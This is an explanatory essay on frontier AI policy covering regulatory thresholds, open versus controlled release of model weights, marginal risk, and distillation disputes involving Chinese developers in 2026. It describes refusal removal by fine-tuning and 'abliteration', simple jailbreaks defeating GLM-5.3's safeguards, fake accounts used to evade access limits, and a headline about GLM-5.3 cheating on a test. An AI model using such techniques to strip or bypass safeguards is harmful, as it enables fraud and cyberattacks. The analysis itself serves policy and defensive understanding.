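Suppose somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model, uploads the result under a false name and disappears. Thousands of people download it, and one of them uses it to commit fraud. The fraudster can face prosecution if caught, but the other downloaders still have their copies.

Thresholds based on training compute would almost certainly miss the fine-tune, since removing refusals takes very little compute, and the uploader would be far below any spending threshold. Model-based and company-based rules can do most before the original developer publishes the weights. They could require the developer to test how easily others can remove the safeguards, and to consider the result when deciding whether to publish. Once the weights are public, the main protection is the resilience that supporters of use-based regulation recommend, which here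 means banks that can spot a fraudulent payment whoever wrote the message.

### Combining the three

Ball and Ramakrishnan separate what triggers a law from what the law requires. A law could apply to any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as that model. They regard this as a sensible intermediate step. The AI Kill Switch Act also combines company and model thresholds. According to Klonick, it would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train.

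*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that suits the purpose of the rule. A limit on staff numbers can spare start-ups from paperwork, test results can identify models that are useful for cyberattacks, and user numbers can show which models many people depend on. Maldonado would keep frontier safety laws separate from discrimination and privacy laws, which depend more on how people use AI, and would add cross-references where they overlap. The medical chatbot could then come under health rules while a frontier regulator oversaw the developer of its model. The developer would have to give the chatbot's maker the information it needed.

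Open weights are harder to fit into such a combination. A supporter of use-based regulation may want developers to publish their models and society to spend more on defences, while a supporter of model-based regulation may want a regulator to be able to stop publication. Choosing a threshold cannot settle this disagreement, which depends largely on how much danger a release would add to what people can already do.

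## Controlled access and the spread of a model's abilities

The danger of a release also depends on how much control the developer keeps afterwards. Under controlled access, chosen people use a hosted model, and its developer can monitor their use, change the conditions and withdraw access. Proliferation is the spread of a model's abilities to people whom the original developer cannot monitor or cut off. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the developer can see how people use the model, refuse a particular user, repair a fault, and withdraw the model.

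| | See use | Refuse a user | Repair a fault | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Yes | Yes, if it recognises them | Yes | Yes |
| API | Requests and replies, but often not the person behind them | Yes, for its direct customers | Yes, except in a customer's own prompts and filters | Yes |
| Vetted-user programme | Yes | Yes, before they start | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | No | No | Only for holders who install a new version | No |
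| Stolen weights | No | No | No | No |

A developer has fairly loose control over a public chatbot, because a banned user with a new email address may look like a new customer. With an API, the developer often deals with another company rather than with the person typing. If somebody misuses a shop's customer-service chatbot, the developer may be able to identify only the shop, and cutting off the shop cuts off all its customers. A vetted-user programme gives the most control because the developer checks who users are before giving them access. But closing a user's account does not take back what the model has already produced, such as a working program for breaking into a server.

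Open and stolen weights spread differently, although they look almost the same in the table. Anyone can download published weights, including people who defend computer systems, while a thief may keep stolen weights secret and the developer may not know about the theft. Vetting people does not help much if the developer then gives them the weights. Meta shared its LLaMA model with vetted applicants in 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

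Abilities can also spread without any weights leaving the developer's computers, through a student model or a model that another company trains independently. The developer can then answer yes to all four questions about its own model, even though people unknown to it can use another model with the same abilities.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) did much to shape the idea of controlled access as a safety measure. Earlier discussion of how to release AI research was mostly about which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that a model is both information, because people can copy the file, and a tool, because it does useful work. A developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them a copy.

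Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would let them escape the controls on use. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, since approved users could reach it only through a web page or an API. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for this arrangement.

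Shevlane doubted that withholding part of the information could achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers had built a chatbot, DialoGPT, and worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot. No amount of information would let people use the chatbot only for good purposes.

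Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. OpenAI had tried staged release in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, also stressed that controlling access concentrates power in whoever grants it. The six levels are not evenly spaced, since the answers to all four questions change at once between API access and downloadable access.

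### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

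Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explained on launch day that Anthropic believed models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would soon be common and that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and to join several exploits into a complete attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe this ability and give it as one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

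Glasswing relied more on vetting people than on filtering their requests. Filters that cannot distinguish a security tester's requests from a criminal's would have repeatedly interfered with the partners' work. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, records that classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block it.

Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was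 about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or for tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model rather than more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better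 than earlier AI tools. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves defenders a lot of work.

The restriction therefore probably withheld the ability to build exploits more than the ability to find flaws. That was the better ability to withhold, because defenders can repair a flaw without a polished attack on it, although a working exploit helps prove that the flaw is real.

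In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post from September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws. They also announced that the head start was over. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

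Anthropic has an interest in showing that a rival's open model is dangerous. But the testing company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 better at multistage attacks than any other open-weight model it had tried. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once.

Anthropic still restricts its least filtered models, but it has replaced the short list of partners with a regular application process. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the less filtered counterpart of Fable 5.2, if they pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes, and some business customers can access it through a separate security product.

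### What a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, because the model runs without the developer's servers. Shevlane thought this especially serious because developers are bad at predicting what a technology will do. A model that seems harmless at release may become dangerous a year later, when somebody builds a better tool for it to use.

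The developer also cannot rely on the model to keep refusing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and found that it may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompts well. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with "abliteration", a technique that weakens a model's refusals by altering its weights. Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

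Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can choose to keep them private, publish a weaker model instead, or let defenders use the model first. Z.ai let defenders go first with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but hardly enough to get the fixes onto everyone's computers.

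A developer can also try to keep a model from learning certain abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by early November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions.

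That doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still succeeded four times out of five. Moonshot said it also outperformed its predecessor. General programming ability probably explains much of this, since someone who understands how a program works already knows much of what they need to break it. Filtering might work better for a subject such as virology, where the dangerous knowledge is less closely tied to skills that most customers want.

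Removing material from training should be harder to reverse than a refusal, because a refusal leaves the ability in the weights. But anyone with the weights, some suitable text and enough computing power could fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. The amount of text and computing power this takes matters more than the 9.5-point drop, and a developer could measure it before release by trying to restore the knowledge.

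### How far open models trail closed ones

Controlled access delays the spread of a model's abilities only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Estimates of how long that takes vary with the abilities and models compared.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the newest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models and was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days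 behind. In May, Epoch AI had used its own index to estimate that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. The lag can vary a good deal between skills. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score on browser exploits after four months. Help Net Security reports that on Irregular's multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 was following a path that closed models had started on about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

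These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One explanation is that models do better on questions resembling their training material. Irregular found a similar effect when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so this may not affect the comparison much.

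Anyone who obtains a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on the index used, a much larger gap than four months. A criminal who has only a laptop is therefore further behind than the four-month figure suggests, but could rent the chips with a stolen credit card.

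In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation might increase Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model in January and sells it to the public with filters in March, and an equally capable open model comes out in July. The lag measured from the public release would be four months, although defenders would have had six. They would need that time to find each flaw, write a fix, and get people to install it.

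The last step is often slow, and a fix can itself help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Faster updates, rather than a longer head start, would have solved this problem.

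Once an equally capable open model is released, keeping the older model restricted achieves little and may hinder defenders who failed the vetting. By then, the developer probably has a stronger model and must decide whether to restrict that one too.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. By this measure, a powerful open model is not necessarily dangerous to release. They set out six steps for assessing marginal risk: naming the threat, estimating the risk without open models, considering existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily society could defend against it, and stating the assumptions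 made.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found most of those studies incomplete. For example, researchers might show that a model could explain how to handle a dangerous virus, but not check whether a web search would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues thought that open image models had clearly worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people, but that the evidence that open models increased the risk from hacking was weak.

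The argument about hacking was reasonable in 2024, but the same method now gives the opposite answer for some models. In July 2026, an attacker who wanted to build browser exploits with a closed model had to get past its filters or pass a vetting process. In September, the same attacker could download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals. The attacker still had to pay to run the model, and skilled hackers could already build exploits by hand, but the release made the work easier for everybody else. The answer for phishing emails has not changed, since almost any model will write one.

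It is more useful to compare a new open model with what a likely attacker could already get than with the last open model or the best closed one. If each open model is compared with the last, every release may add only a little, and the additions can build up to a great deal without any single one looking unacceptable. The best closed model is a poor baseline because attackers may not have access to it. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that would permit an open copy of Mythos Preview, which already existed, even though only a few organisations could use it.

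Supporters and critics of open release also disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. Supporters can point out that people have predicted disaster from open models since GPT-2, and that withholding a useful model is sure to deprive people of its benefits, while the danger is speculative. Critics reply that a developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model but not a mistaken release. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before a release than after it, but not to treat every model alike, since most open models are far behind the frontier in every dangerous ability.

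### The case for openness

Releasing a model's weights may be worth it even if the release carries some marginal risk, because outside researchers can then look inside the model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. AISI, which warns about the permanent risks of open release, uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Shevlane suggested that researchers could instead examine a private model remotely, through an interface built for the purpose. That would help, but the developer would decide who got access and which experiments they could run, even for research that might embarrass it. Open weights do not allow complete scrutiny either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found none that fully disclosed how its developer had put together the training data.

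Open models also push prices down. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives open models much of the credit. Cheaper chips, better software and competition among closed developers must have contributed too. But a closed developer can't easily charge a high price for something people can run themselves. Open models don't all need to match the frontier in hacking or virology to have this effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in general ability even with some of its hacking ability removed.

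Independence is harder to reconcile with controlled access. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language too small to interest the big companies. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A business may want independence so that it doesn't have to rebuild its software whenever a supplier changes or retires a model. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 without warning after a US government order. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports that Mozilla used this event as an argument for open models.

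Shevlane responded to the complaint that structured access puts too much power in the hands of AI companies by proposing that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or that governments could regulate them. This addresses the worry that a company will favour its friends or shut out its rivals. It does not protect users from being cut off by a government, because the power to withdraw a dangerous model can also be used to withdraw one that people depend on. A foreign hospital or ministry may have more reason to fear that than anything Anthropic or OpenAI would do on its own.

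A developer could guarantee such users a notice period, or promise to publish the weights once stronger open models exist, but neither would fully protect them in an emergency. Publishing a somewhat less capable model would, and a model six months behind the frontier is usually good enough for translation, record-keeping and most other ordinary work.

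## Distillation: copying a model's abilities through its answers

A rival can train a model (the student) on the answers of a developer's model (the teacher), even if the developer keeps the teacher's weights private. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, but the dispute is about distilling somebody else's model.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

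In the classic method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer, not just from its final answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others, presented this as a way to shrink models that were too slow or expensive to offer to large numbers of users. Even the probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than it gives "carrot". A student that learns these proportions learns something about which things resemble each other.

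Suppose a language model knows only three words and has to continue "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives "mat" a score of 5, "sofa" 3 and "moon" 0. A formula called softmax turns each score z into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, the same setting that controls how much chance affects a chatbot's choice of words. At a temperature of 1, the three probabilities are 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 per cent. At 2 they are about 69, 25 and 6 per cent. The higher temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training, which then tries to minimise this loss:

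L = T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q₁ is the student's at temperature 1. The correct answer, y, puts a probability of 1 on the word that came next. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σ a_i ln b_i, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. The factor T² keeps the first term from losing influence as T rises, and λ is a weight that Hinton and colleagues usually kept low.

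If an untrained student gives "mat", "sofa" and "moon" scores of 2, 0 and 2, its probabilities at a temperature of 2 are about 42, 16 and 42 per cent, and the first cross-entropy is 1.12. A perfect match with the teacher would reduce it to 0.77, so training raises the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" and lowers that of "moon". The second term depends only on the probability of "mat", the right word, so it would not train the student to rank "sofa" above "moon".

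Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3.

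### Learning from answers alone

A customer of a hosted model normally gets text without the full list of probabilities behind it. The text is enough for a simpler kind of distillation, in which the distiller sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict them token by token.

The two methods are closely related. If the teacher completed the sentence about the cat 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, it would write "mat" about 876 times, "sofa" 118 times and "moon" 6 times. The student's average loss over those replies would be close to H(p, q) at that temperature, so training pushes the student towards the same proportions. Sampled text is a noisier and more expensive way to get the information, so distillers need a lot of it. In practice, they ask many different questions and rely on the student to generalise.

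Stanford researchers showed how cheap distillation could be with Alpaca, a model they released in March 2023. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500, then fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on them for less than $100. In a small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's confident style much better than its accuracy, and that the style easily fooled human raters. Alpaca could learn to answer like a much larger model, but most of its knowledge still came from LLaMA.

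Answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher model's reasoning, which many models write out before they reply. A student model can learn little from the solution to a hard problem alone, but the reasoning shows it each step. Developers now often hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student may then never train on a sentence the teacher wrote.

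None of these methods copies the teacher's weights, code or architecture. As Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the model remains a black box to the distiller. The student has its own weights, usually from its own pre-training, and may be built quite differently. It comes closest to the teacher on the kinds of question the distiller asked. Someone who stole the weights would get all of the teacher's abilities, including those nobody has thought to ask about.

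### The reports of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. It also said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

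OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Google published a report on attempts to distil its models.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), counted more exchanges for Alibaba alone in three months than the February report had counted for all three companies together.

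| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

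Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of these replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. The figures also come from Anthropic's logs, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with all six companies.

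If the answers in the February report's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 460 times as many. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, the total would be only about 1 per cent of V3's training text. The 2,000-token assumption seems to be of the right order of magnitude, since MeriTalk reports that US agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of interactions.

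Nobody could pre-train a frontier model on so little text, but fine-tuning needs far less text than pre-training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were more than enough, but DeepSeek's 150,000 were few.

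The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and listing the American models each had targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

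### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific accusation came between those two documents. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model yet, with 2.8 trillion weights. On several tests it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs.

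Moonshot does not seem to have replied formally, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, responded on X. He wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and sarcastically claimed a world record for training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other AI specialists called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

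Xian's dates omit Anthropic's first launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. A government order cut customers off later that month, and access seems to have returned on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have begun collecting answers more than five weeks before K3's release, with a gap while access was cut off. That is far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but distillation mostly happens in the later stages of training, so the dates do not rule it out. Lambert, who knows those stages well, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. A first round of fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process, and Moonshot would have had to fit the rest into the remaining time.

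There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. Soon after its release, users shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did the same in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert explains that a student model trained to predict Claude's text will pick up phrases that recur in it, including Claude's name. Some of that text could have come from the public web, where people post Claude's replies, but this would more easily explain K3 calling itself Claude occasionally than regularly. In either case, the name doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or from the older Opus models.

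Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 21 July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Technically, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately puts into its model's output. Bessent gave no details and may have meant only this kind of borrowed phrase.

Anthropic's September report supports the broader accusation but not the one about Fable. It attributes 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and describes a system for extracting Claude's reasoning to train Moonshot's models. But it says the campaigns Anthropic found targeted Opus-class models, and it mentions Fable only in connection with Zhipu's campaign. Anthropic had the logs and good reason to report any copying of its best model. The government may have had other intelligence, but on the public evidence, K3 probably learned something from Claude and little or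 nothing from Fable.

Everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Anthropic was selling Fable and had argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China. The Trump administration was threatening sanctions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, Moonshot had told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, and investors would presumably value a model less if it looked like a copy. Lambert's research depends on open models remaining acceptable, though the argument about timing doesn't rest on that.

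China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It pointed to the short interval between the releases, said that the accusations lacked evidence, and called them a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has done so. It used text from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts. American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in the spring that his company xAI had done so with OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally did.

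### How much distillation adds

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a distillation experiment that used its own model, R1, as the teacher. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with R1's help. One of them, based on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher.

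This doesn't show how much distillation helps a company that is already close to the frontier, because R1 was far stronger than its students and DeepSeek had complete access to its reasoning. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into an area where it is weak, such as research-level physics, because a few good answers give the model a starting point. After that, the developer has to generate and filter its own data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. As developers have used more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers has contributed less to the final result. Teams that publish their whole training method have also had trouble using the most capable models as teachers, and have often got better results from a smaller one.

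Lambert also doubts that using Claude as a grader helped DeepSeek much, because there were few samples and grading is an unreliable signal. Using a frontier model to grade the amount of reinforcement learning that a competitive model needs would be very expensive.

Sokhansanj argued in July that nobody knew how much distillation contributed, because DeepSeek had one of China's best models even though it had made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. That was a good argument when the only figure for DeepSeek was 150,000 exchanges. It is weaker now that Anthropic has counted 12.1 million in two weeks, although those exchanges came too late to explain DeepSeek's earlier success.

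Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved a student model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contained little about either, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. This is plausible, but the September report gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

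The agencies' advisory makes the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' method. It also says that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost for V3 leaves out the data obtained this way. This does not show that V3 would have been a poor model without the data. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with the small Qwen model, and nobody appears to have published such a test for a frontier model. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI investigate. For now, distillation looks like a way to catch up faster and more cheaply, at least for a company that already has good researchers, a strong base model and a lot of chips.

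### Whether safeguards carry over

Distillation cannot copy the filters, account checks and records that surround a teacher model such as Claude, because they are not in its answers. It can copy refusals, which are part of the teacher's text. If a distiller asked how to make nerve gas and trained the student on the refusal, the student would learn to refuse too. But a company that wants a model that is better at programming asks about programming, and can delete any refusals before training.

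Penligent describes a July experiment in which the company CTGT used a DeepSeek model to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. The gpt-oss model got better at finance, but CTGT found no statistically significant sign that it had picked up the DeepSeek model's tendency to answer sensitive questions selectively. This suggests that a Chinese model that learned programming from Claude would not also learn Claude's caution about weapons.

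Traits can sometimes pass from one model to another through apparently unrelated text. Researchers, including some from an Anthropic fellowship programme, gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, so it should not affect a Kimi or DeepSeek model trained on Claude's answers. It could matter when a developer distils one version of its own model into another.

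Tests of finished models are consistent with this but don't prove it. An April evaluation found that Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 fairly closely in areas with both peaceful and dangerous uses, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. But Moonshot may have put less work into refusals, which a model trained without a teacher would also need. Anthropic's claim that safeguards "do not transfer" is therefore broadly right, but the student's developer decides whether to give it safeguards of its own.

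### Making distillation harder

A developer cannot make its answers useless for training without also making them less useful to customers, because clear, correct and well-explained answers are good for both. Most defences therefore try to identify the distiller. A distiller is hard to recognise from one programming question, but tens of thousands of similar questions aimed at the same ability do not look like ordinary work. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such patterns, asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and bans groups of accounts that it can trace to one organisation. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models.

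Other defences limit what an answer reveals. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training a student model, and Anthropic encrypts the original. According to the September report, some companies obtained unsummarised reasoning before Anthropic tightened this protection.

The joint advisory suggests subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. This might spoil a training set, and the distiller might not notice until the student model performed badly. But a false alarm would leave an honest customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. For example, a programmer could put faulty code into a product that thousands of people use. Refusing the request would be more honest, although it would also show the distiller that the developer had noticed the copying.

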